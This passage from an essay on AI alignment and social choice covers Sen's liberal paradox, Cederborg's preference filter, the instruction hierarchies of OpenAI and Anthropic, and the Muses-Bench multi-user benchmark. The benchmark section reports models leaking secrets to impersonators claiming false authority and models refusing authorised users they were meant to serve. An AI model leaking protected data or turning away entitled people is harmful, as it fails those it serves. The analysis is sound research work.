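Economists usually avoid these difficulties by ignoring some objections. If a tax reform would make life easier for heretics, for example, they don't reject it just because some people want heretics to suffer. An AI designer could also ignore such objections, but would then have to say which objections count.

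### Sen's liberal paradox

One possibility is to give people a veto only over their own affairs. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, uses the examples of how you paint your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. These should be up to you, even if most of your neighbours prefer something else. Sen showed that even a little of this control can conflict with the Pareto principle.

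The best-known example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Two people, whom philosophers usually call Prude and Lewd, rank the three possibilities as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

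Prude dislikes the book but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy it, but would enjoy the thought of Prude reading it even more. The paradox then takes three steps:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business. He prefers that nobody reads it, so "nobody" must rank above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's own business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd" must rank above "nobody".
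3. Both of them would rather Prude read it than Lewd. By the Pareto principle, "Prude" must rank above "Lewd".

Each option now ranks below another, so none is acceptable. Sen proved that no rule can avoid this for every combination of preferences if it respects the Pareto principle and gives each of at least two people the final say over one pair of options. Sen's proof, unlike Arrow's, does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, so information about how strongly people feel would not remove the conflict.

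Gibbard replied in 1974 that people sometimes have good reason not to use their rights. If Prude uses his right to choose that nobody reads the book rather than read it himself, Lewd can use his own right and read it, which is Prude's worst outcome. Under Gibbard's rule, Prude's right lapses because using it would backfire. Lewd's right does not lapse, because nothing is worse for him than nobody reading the book. With Prude's right set aside, the result is that Prude reads the book, which both men prefer to Lewd reading it.

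However, Prude may never have agreed to give up his right. Even if he did agree, he would still rather close the book once Lewd had promised not to read it, so someone would have to watch him read. The right was supposed partly to protect him from that kind of supervision.

In the same year, Nozick argued that rights limit which outcomes a group can choose from, rather than helping to rank them. On his view, people use their rights first, and the group chooses among the options that remain. Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, so the group has nothing left to decide. The two can still make a deal, but nobody may impose one on them just because both would prefer the result. Nozick's approach keeps both rights and gives up the Pareto principle. An AI librarian that followed Nozick would lend the book to Lewd, while one that followed Gibbard would hand it to Prude.

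According to Zamora Bonilla, the philosopher Hun Chung proved in 2019 that individual rights can still clash with the Pareto principle under more sophisticated assumptions. Another solution is to ignore preferences about other people's reading, as Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences would. Prude would then have no reason to prefer reading the book to letting Lewd read it, so the third step would fail and Lewd would get the book.

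### Who decides what an AI wants for you

Cederborg's own solution also works by filtering preferences. A powerful AI would be very good at getting whatever outcome it sought for a person, so that person's safety depends on which outcome it seeks. If the AI takes its goals from billions of people, each of them has almost no say in the outcome it seeks for them. Cederborg therefore proposes that every safe design should give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to them.

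*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that no AI that does what a group wants can also give each person meaningful influence over preferences about themselves. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants him to become someone who doesn't. An AI could change him without any side effects. Everyone, including Dave, agrees that this is what the group wants. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any views about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but one that gives him meaningful influence over preferences about himself will leave him alone.

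This rules out a system that always follows a group's overall wishes. But Cederborg reaches this result by assuming that nobody in the group, including Dave, values autonomy. Real groups often prevent the majority from deciding some matters, and an AI could serve a group under such rules. Cederborg would say that such an AI no longer simply does what the group wants, but that part of the disagreement is about words. The practical question is whether Dave's protection is built into the AI or lasts only as long as enough other people support it.

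Cederborg also compares a group's members to a person's cells. Someone who wanted to upload their mind to a computer might be content for every cell in their body to die, and an AI that carried out this wish would have made no mistake. Cederborg argues that doing what a group wants could likewise be terrible for its members. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that a group's wishes must be good for everyone in it. But unlike cells, a group's members have wishes that shape what the group wants, and most of them want to avoid being hurt.

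For the parliament, Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless the preference shows concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of the AI considering it. Under this rule, the malicious 1% in Yudkowsky's example could no longer threaten anyone. If the worst they could do was leave everyone else with 0, the random dictator would give the others an expected value of 0.99, so the others would have to concede almost nothing.

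Cederborg says that giving everyone this influence creates no contradictions, because it applies to which preferences the AI adopts and not to which outcomes occur. In Sen's example, Prude could refuse to let the AI count Lewd's wish that Prude read the book, and Lewd could refuse to let it count Prude's wish that Lewd not read it. Lewd would then read the book. This involves no contradiction, but both men would have preferred a different result, so the AI violates the Pareto principle with respect to their original preferences.

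The exception for well-being could let some unwelcome preferences back in. A fanatic might believe that punishment will save a heretic's soul, and Prude might believe that the book will corrupt Lewd. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the rule would exclude the fanatic, but Prude is a harder case. Removing the exception would let Lewd decide, but the AI would then also have to ignore parents' wishes for their baby, because a baby cannot approve of anything.

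The rule might also exclude too much. Victims of a violent attack may want the attacker in prison, and the attacker will probably not approve. The AI could still count the victims' wish to be safe, which is about their own lives, but it would have to ignore their wish for punishment, which some people consider a matter of justice.

The commenter suggested a narrower filter that would remove only the wish for other people to be worse off. It would still count people's wish for Dave to stop cracking his knuckles, but not a wish for him to suffer. Cederborg answers that someone might want heretics to undergo a particular treatment because the universe would seem better arranged that way, without caring whether they suffered. Others might object to any AI that failed to punish heretics. Designers could not list every motive for wanting something terrible to happen to another person. They do not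 need to if that person has a say, though they still have to identify whom each preference is about.

Cederborg does not expect later safeguards to replace this condition. Designers could give someone a final veto over the AI's goals, or build an AI that explains the consequences before it acts. Either measure might prevent a disaster. But both might fail, and designers could add them to any goal, good or bad, so they do little to help designers choose a goal.

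Cederborg goes further and argues that without the condition, a powerful AI serving a group would on average be worse than extinction for an ordinary person. The examples show that a person would have no guarantee of good treatment, but they do not establish this stronger claim, because the likelihood of bad treatment depends on what other people want and how the AI combines their wishes. If the AI simply added up utilities, one malicious person among 100 would have to gain more than 9,900 points to outweigh a loss of 100 for each of the others. The parliament was unusually dangerous because its fallback gave bargaining power to people who wanted to hurt others.

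The condition would also not settle the dispute in the shared home. Ana and Ben want late parties for their own enjoyment. Their preference does not refer to Chloe, so the AI would count it in full, even though she would lose sleep. Cederborg accepts that the condition is necessary for safety but far from sufficient. A designer could extend the condition to every preference that affects Chloe, which would let her block late parties. But Ana could then block quiet evenings, and the result would again depend on what happens when nobody agrees.

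## One assistant answering to several people

If Chloe owned the shared home and Ana and Ben rented rooms from her, most people would expect the home system to follow her noise rule rather than add up everyone's utilities. Companies that sell AI assistants already settle many conflicts this way, by ranking the people who give instructions.

### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the document's ranking of who directs the model: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Developers here include any business that builds a product on the model.

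An earlier version of OpenAI's Spec (2025) sets out the levels of authority in full. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

| Level | Source of the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | Businesses and programmers | OpenAI |
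| User | People using the product | Developers and OpenAI |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Model Spec | Users, developers and OpenAI, even by implication |
| No authority | Quoted text, web pages, results from other software | Not an instruction at all |

Ana, Ben and Chloe are all users, so the table doesn't rank them. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. That makes sense when one person changes their mind. But if the three residents shared a conversation and the system applied the rule literally, the home would get whatever the last speaker wanted. A developer could prevent this by choosing an aggregation rule, such as following the majority, or by making the decision for the residents and setting quiet hours.

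OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose customers in an open market. Competition protects someone choosing between chat apps better than it protects a tenant whose landlord installed the system, because the tenant would have to move out to escape it.

People outside the conversation have no authority over the model. If a neighbour emails the home system to complain about noise, the system can use the email as information but doesn't have to obey it. The Spec protects outsiders in other ways. One of its five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example in which a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. The model should plan his birthday around ramen and mini-golf and leave his sobriety out of the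 invitation.

In another of the Spec's examples, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model may not invent a death in the family and has to admit that it failed. A system that added up welfare might well lie here, since $150 probably matters more to the traveller than to the airline. OpenAI's rule against lying applies regardless of how much the money matters to each.

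The revision also changed the principle of controlling side effects from root-level to user-level, so users can explicitly override it. The bans on the most serious harms remain, but they would not cover a neighbour's lost sleep.

OpenAI has also taken a position on extrapolated wishes, which Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to act on. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. The model should not treat its guess about the user's later view as settling the matter.

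Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should give the most trust to Anthropic, then to "operators", the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude, and then to users. The order is not strict, because users have some protections that operators cannot remove. For example, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Operators can also tell Claude which user has authority over which matters, such as one person over a project's design and another over its budget. Claude does not take orders from third parties, but it should still be honest and considerate towards them. If it negotiates with Chloe on Ana's behalf, it should not lie to Chloe, though it does not have to represent her interests.

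Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. But both companies decide for themselves who ranks where and depend on their models being able to follow the ranking.

### Muses-Bench

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested that ability in 26 models with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. They describe the task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

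*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*), where *a* must be a permitted action.

This is a weighted sum of utilities like Harsanyi's, but someone outside the system sets the weights and the list of permitted actions. Hard constraints can remove actions that would satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting request, or that would reveal private information to anyone without permission to see it.

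A hard constraint is stronger than a large weight. Suppose Chloe, the owner, has weight *w*, and *n* lodgers with Ana's preferences have weight 1 each. Quiet all day scores 10*w*, quiet after eleven scores 6*n* + 5*w*, and parties at any hour score 10*n*. Chloe gets her favourite rule, quiet all day, only if *w* is above 1.2*n*, so a weight of 3 is enough against two lodgers but not against three. If her authority is a hard constraint, she gets it no matter how many lodgers there are or how much they mind.

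The benchmark has three scenarios, each a special case of this formula:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive tells the model to halt a project and draft an announcement, while an engineer wants to continue and blog about it. The model must choose which instructions to accept and then carry them out. Authority runs from 1 for an intern to 10 for a top executive.
- **Access to secrets.** The model guards something like a salary database. It should answer the head of human resources but refuse an engineer, who may apply pressure, pretend to be someone else or claim false authorisation.
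- **Scheduling.** The model must find a meeting time that suits everyone whose attendance is required. Some participants reveal when they are free only if it asks.

The first scenario has two scores. The selection score rewards the model for accepting valid instructions and penalises it for accepting invalid ones. If three instructions are valid and the model accepts those three plus one more, it scores 2 × 3/(4 + 3) = 86%. The other score measures whether the model's response follows the accepted instructions, including details such as word limits. The table gives results for six of the models, in per cent.

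| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised people | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 47.6 |
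| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked a secret, but it often failed to answer people who were entitled to the information. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so a model can keep secrets without refusing nearly everyone. Models also tended to keep secrets less reliably in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's secrecy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth.

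Nearly every model performed worse when users were in conflict. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out instructions with an accuracy of 0.86 when users' requests were compatible and 0.62 when they conflicted. The strongest models' scores fell less, from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of these drops may come from the requests in the conflict cases being harder to carry out, rather than from having to choose between people. Yang, Zhu and colleagues checked this by giving four models requests from the same cases with only one user present.

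| Model | Several users: compatible → conflicting | One user: requests from the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 → 73.6 | 87.3 → 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 → 77.3 | 86.4 → 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 → 49.7 | 61.0 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 → 60.2 | 66.9 → 71.2 |

For the first two models, most or all of the drop remained when nobody disagreed, which suggests that the requests themselves were harder. For the other two, most or all of it disappeared, so the presence of other users was probably the main difficulty. This check did not include Claude Haiku 4.5, so its 24-point drop could have either cause.

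Scheduling gives clearer evidence that serving several people is hard. In a second check on the same four models, using the same calendars, one organiser spoke for everyone, and success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63% to 94% when it had all the participants' constraints from the start. The absolute figures are less reliable, because success rates fell by up to 28 points when a weaker model played the participants.

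An assistant can also give worse service to someone who has done nothing wrong when other people are present. GPT-5.2 properly served authorised users 99.5% of the time when they were alone with it, and 60% of the time when other people were in the conversation, some of them trying to extract secrets. But it leaked secrets far more often when alone with an attacker than when others were present.

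Explaining the rules more clearly did not reliably help. A list of everyone's verified authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. Job titles could also mislead a model. When the researchers gave the most junior person the highest authority and explained that authority came from owning the task, three models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower.

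Muses-Bench tests whether models obey fixed rules of authority, not whether those rules are fair. A model that lets a chief executive overrule an intern gets full marks even if the intern has the better case. Yang, Zhu and colleagues say that their hierarchy is not a recommendation. They think authority in real use should come from things like ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions.

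### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate and agree on such rules, and that the rules should suit the system's social role. The system would then follow these shared norms rather than one user's preferences or the combined preferences of humanity. An accountant helps clients pay less tax but does not forge receipts, even if every client would like that. Similarly, a home system could have the role of a fair caretaker, who helps each resident but does not help one keep another awake.

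They start from the fact that people have different values and will probably continue to. Ana and Chloe may never agree on how much a good party is worth compared with a night's sleep, but they could agree that a caretaker should give notice before a noisy evening and not reveal one resident's secrets to another. They can also support the same norm for different reasons. Ana may want notice so she can invite friends, and Chloe so she can sleep elsewhere. Many AI systems with different roles could then serve different ends, under norms that benefit everyone and limit harm.

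This avoids some of the problems with adding up utilities. Nobody has to put Ana's and Chloe's preferences on one scale each time they disagree, and people can predict what the system will do. But a norm that ignores how strongly people feel has the same weakness as range normalisation and the Borda rule, unless its writers made an exception for serious needs.

Actual agreement is also hard to get. If everyone with a stake in the system must consent, the proposal has the same problem as giving each of them a veto. If most people's consent is enough, the norms come from a vote.

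### Fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, rely on a fair process instead of unanimous consent. Two common accounts say that an AI system should follow human intentions, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think both are incomplete because neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties. For example, being told to be helpful doesn't settle whether the system should help Ana or Chloe. They also object that neither account includes a justification of the system's behaviour to the people it affects, who may have very different beliefs about what is valuable.

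They hold that those people have claims to fair treatment, and that an AI system should follow the principles a fair process would produce. A system could then be misaligned even if it did exactly what its user and developer wanted. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues similarly describe alignment as a relationship between an assistant, its user, its developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned if it serves its developer at its users' expense, or a user at society's expense. This gives Chloe and the neighbour a complaint that a ranking of instructions does not account for.

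A fair process still has to reach a decision, and one well-known method is to imagine people choosing rules without knowing which person they will be. Suppose each resident has an equal chance of turning out to be Ana, Ben or Chloe. Parties at any hour are then worth an average of 20/3 = 6.67 to each of them, quiet after eleven 17/3 = 5.67, and quiet all day 10/3 = 3.33. If they go by the average, all three will choose parties at any hour. This average is Harsanyi's sum divided by three, so the process still aggregates their preferences even though the choice is unanimous. Rawls thought people in this position should make the worst outcome as good as possible, which would give the home quiet after eleven. The process therefore has to include a view about risk, which in this case decides the rule.

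### Approximating an agreement

Even a good process is too slow to repeat for every decision. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should approximate what the affected people would agree to under the right conditions, using shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort. A system would follow an established rule in ordinary cases and think harder about unusual ones.

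Suppose the home has agreed on quiet after eleven, and Ben asks for music until midnight on his birthday. The system estimates a 2% chance that refusing would be a mistake. If the mistake would do 5 points of harm, checking with everyone is worth at most 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points. If checking would annoy the residents by 0.2 points in total, the system should apply the rule. If the mistake would do 50 points of harm, checking could be worth up to 1 point, so the system should check. If it can't reach Chloe, it could estimate whether she would agree, perhaps in return for a quiet evening later.

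Experiments support the idea that people use shortcuts like these. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), Levine and colleagues asked people about a fisherman who wants to use a more powerful new hook. The hook does no harm if one person uses it, but the fish would disappear if many people did. People judged the fisherman's choice less acceptable when many others also wanted the hook, even though nobody else was using it.

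An assistant that reasoned this way would avoid the harm to neighbours described earlier, in which 1,000 residents each run an appliance at the busiest hour and each one makes every neighbour lose 0.002 units. If only ten residents wanted to run an appliance then, the others would each lose 0.02 units and the assistant could allow it. If all 1,000 wanted to, each would lose more than they gained, so the assistant should refuse. It would therefore need to know what the other residents wanted.

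A later study, *When Rules Are Over-Ruled* (2024), examined when people think someone may damage a neighbour's property without permission in return for money from a stranger. People were more willing to allow it when the sum was larger and the damage smaller. Levine and colleagues argue that people imagine the bargain the neighbour would have accepted, and that this explains the answers better than fixed rules or a comparison of total benefits.

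The studies are evidence about how people judge exceptions, but they don't establish that an AI system should make such exceptions on their behalf. Whoever estimates the neighbour's answer may benefit from getting it wrong. For example, an assistant working for Ben has a reason to conclude that Chloe would have said yes. A system that reports to all the residents would be safer, as would a rule that lets Chloe object afterwards.

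### Whether norms replace aggregation

Once the residents have agreed on a norm, the home system no longer has to combine their preferences every evening. But somebody has to choose the norm, and Ana, Ben and Chloe still disagree about whether it should be "parties at any hour", "quiet after eleven" or "quiet all day". Calling the system a caretaker does not settle the disagreement, because Ana and Chloe can have different ideas of a good caretaker.

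Choosing several norms together can make agreement easier. Suppose the home currently allows parties at any hour, and Chloe offers to give up her share of the garage in exchange for quiet after eleven. Her share is worth 2 points to her and 5 to each of the others. Ana and Ben would each lose 4 points from the quiet hours and gain 5 from the garage, while Chloe would gain 5 from the quiet hours and lose 2 from the garage. All three would be better off, and they can see this without comparing one person's points with another's. But if Chloe could offer only part of her share, or add some cleaning, several packages might suit everyone, and choosing between them would again mean deciding who gains most.

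This suggests that role-based norms reduce how often a system has to aggregate and move much of the remaining aggregation to an earlier stage. That can still be worthwhile, because people can debate a norm in public, notice who is missing from the discussion and change the norm later. They can do much less about weights inside a home system. People who benefit from a norm now may also lose under it in future cases, which gives them some reason to be moderate.

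Someone who thinks AI should satisfy preferences can accept nearly all of this. Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian, who held that people should follow the rules that would produce the most welfare if everyone followed them. On that view, promises and professional duties matter because people benefit from being able to rely on them. People also have preferences about norms. If Ana wants the home to keep its agreements even when she would gain from breaking one, her all-things-considered preferences already include that wish. The defender can add that existing norms may be unjust, and that the preferences of the people they burden are some of the best evidence of this. For example, a household would have good reason to drop a norm that the newest resident always does the cleaning.

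Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that this makes "preference" too broad to be useful. If the word covers Ana's enjoyment of parties, her sense of fairness and her views about a caretaker's duties, adding them up mixes different kinds of reasons. A system that treated her sense of fairness as a taste would give it more weight the more strongly she felt, whether or not her argument was good. Gabriel and Keeling's demand for justification raises a similar difficulty. If Chloe asks why she should accept the noise, telling her that the total was higher answers her question only if she has some reason to accept decisions based on totals.

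The preference-based view has an advantage when norms conflict. Suppose the caretaker's norms require it both to respect a resident's plans and to protect everyone's sleep, and a resident plans a party that would keep the others awake. If there is time, the caretaker could ask the residents. Otherwise it needs an estimate of how much each resident would lose and a rule for comparing those losses.
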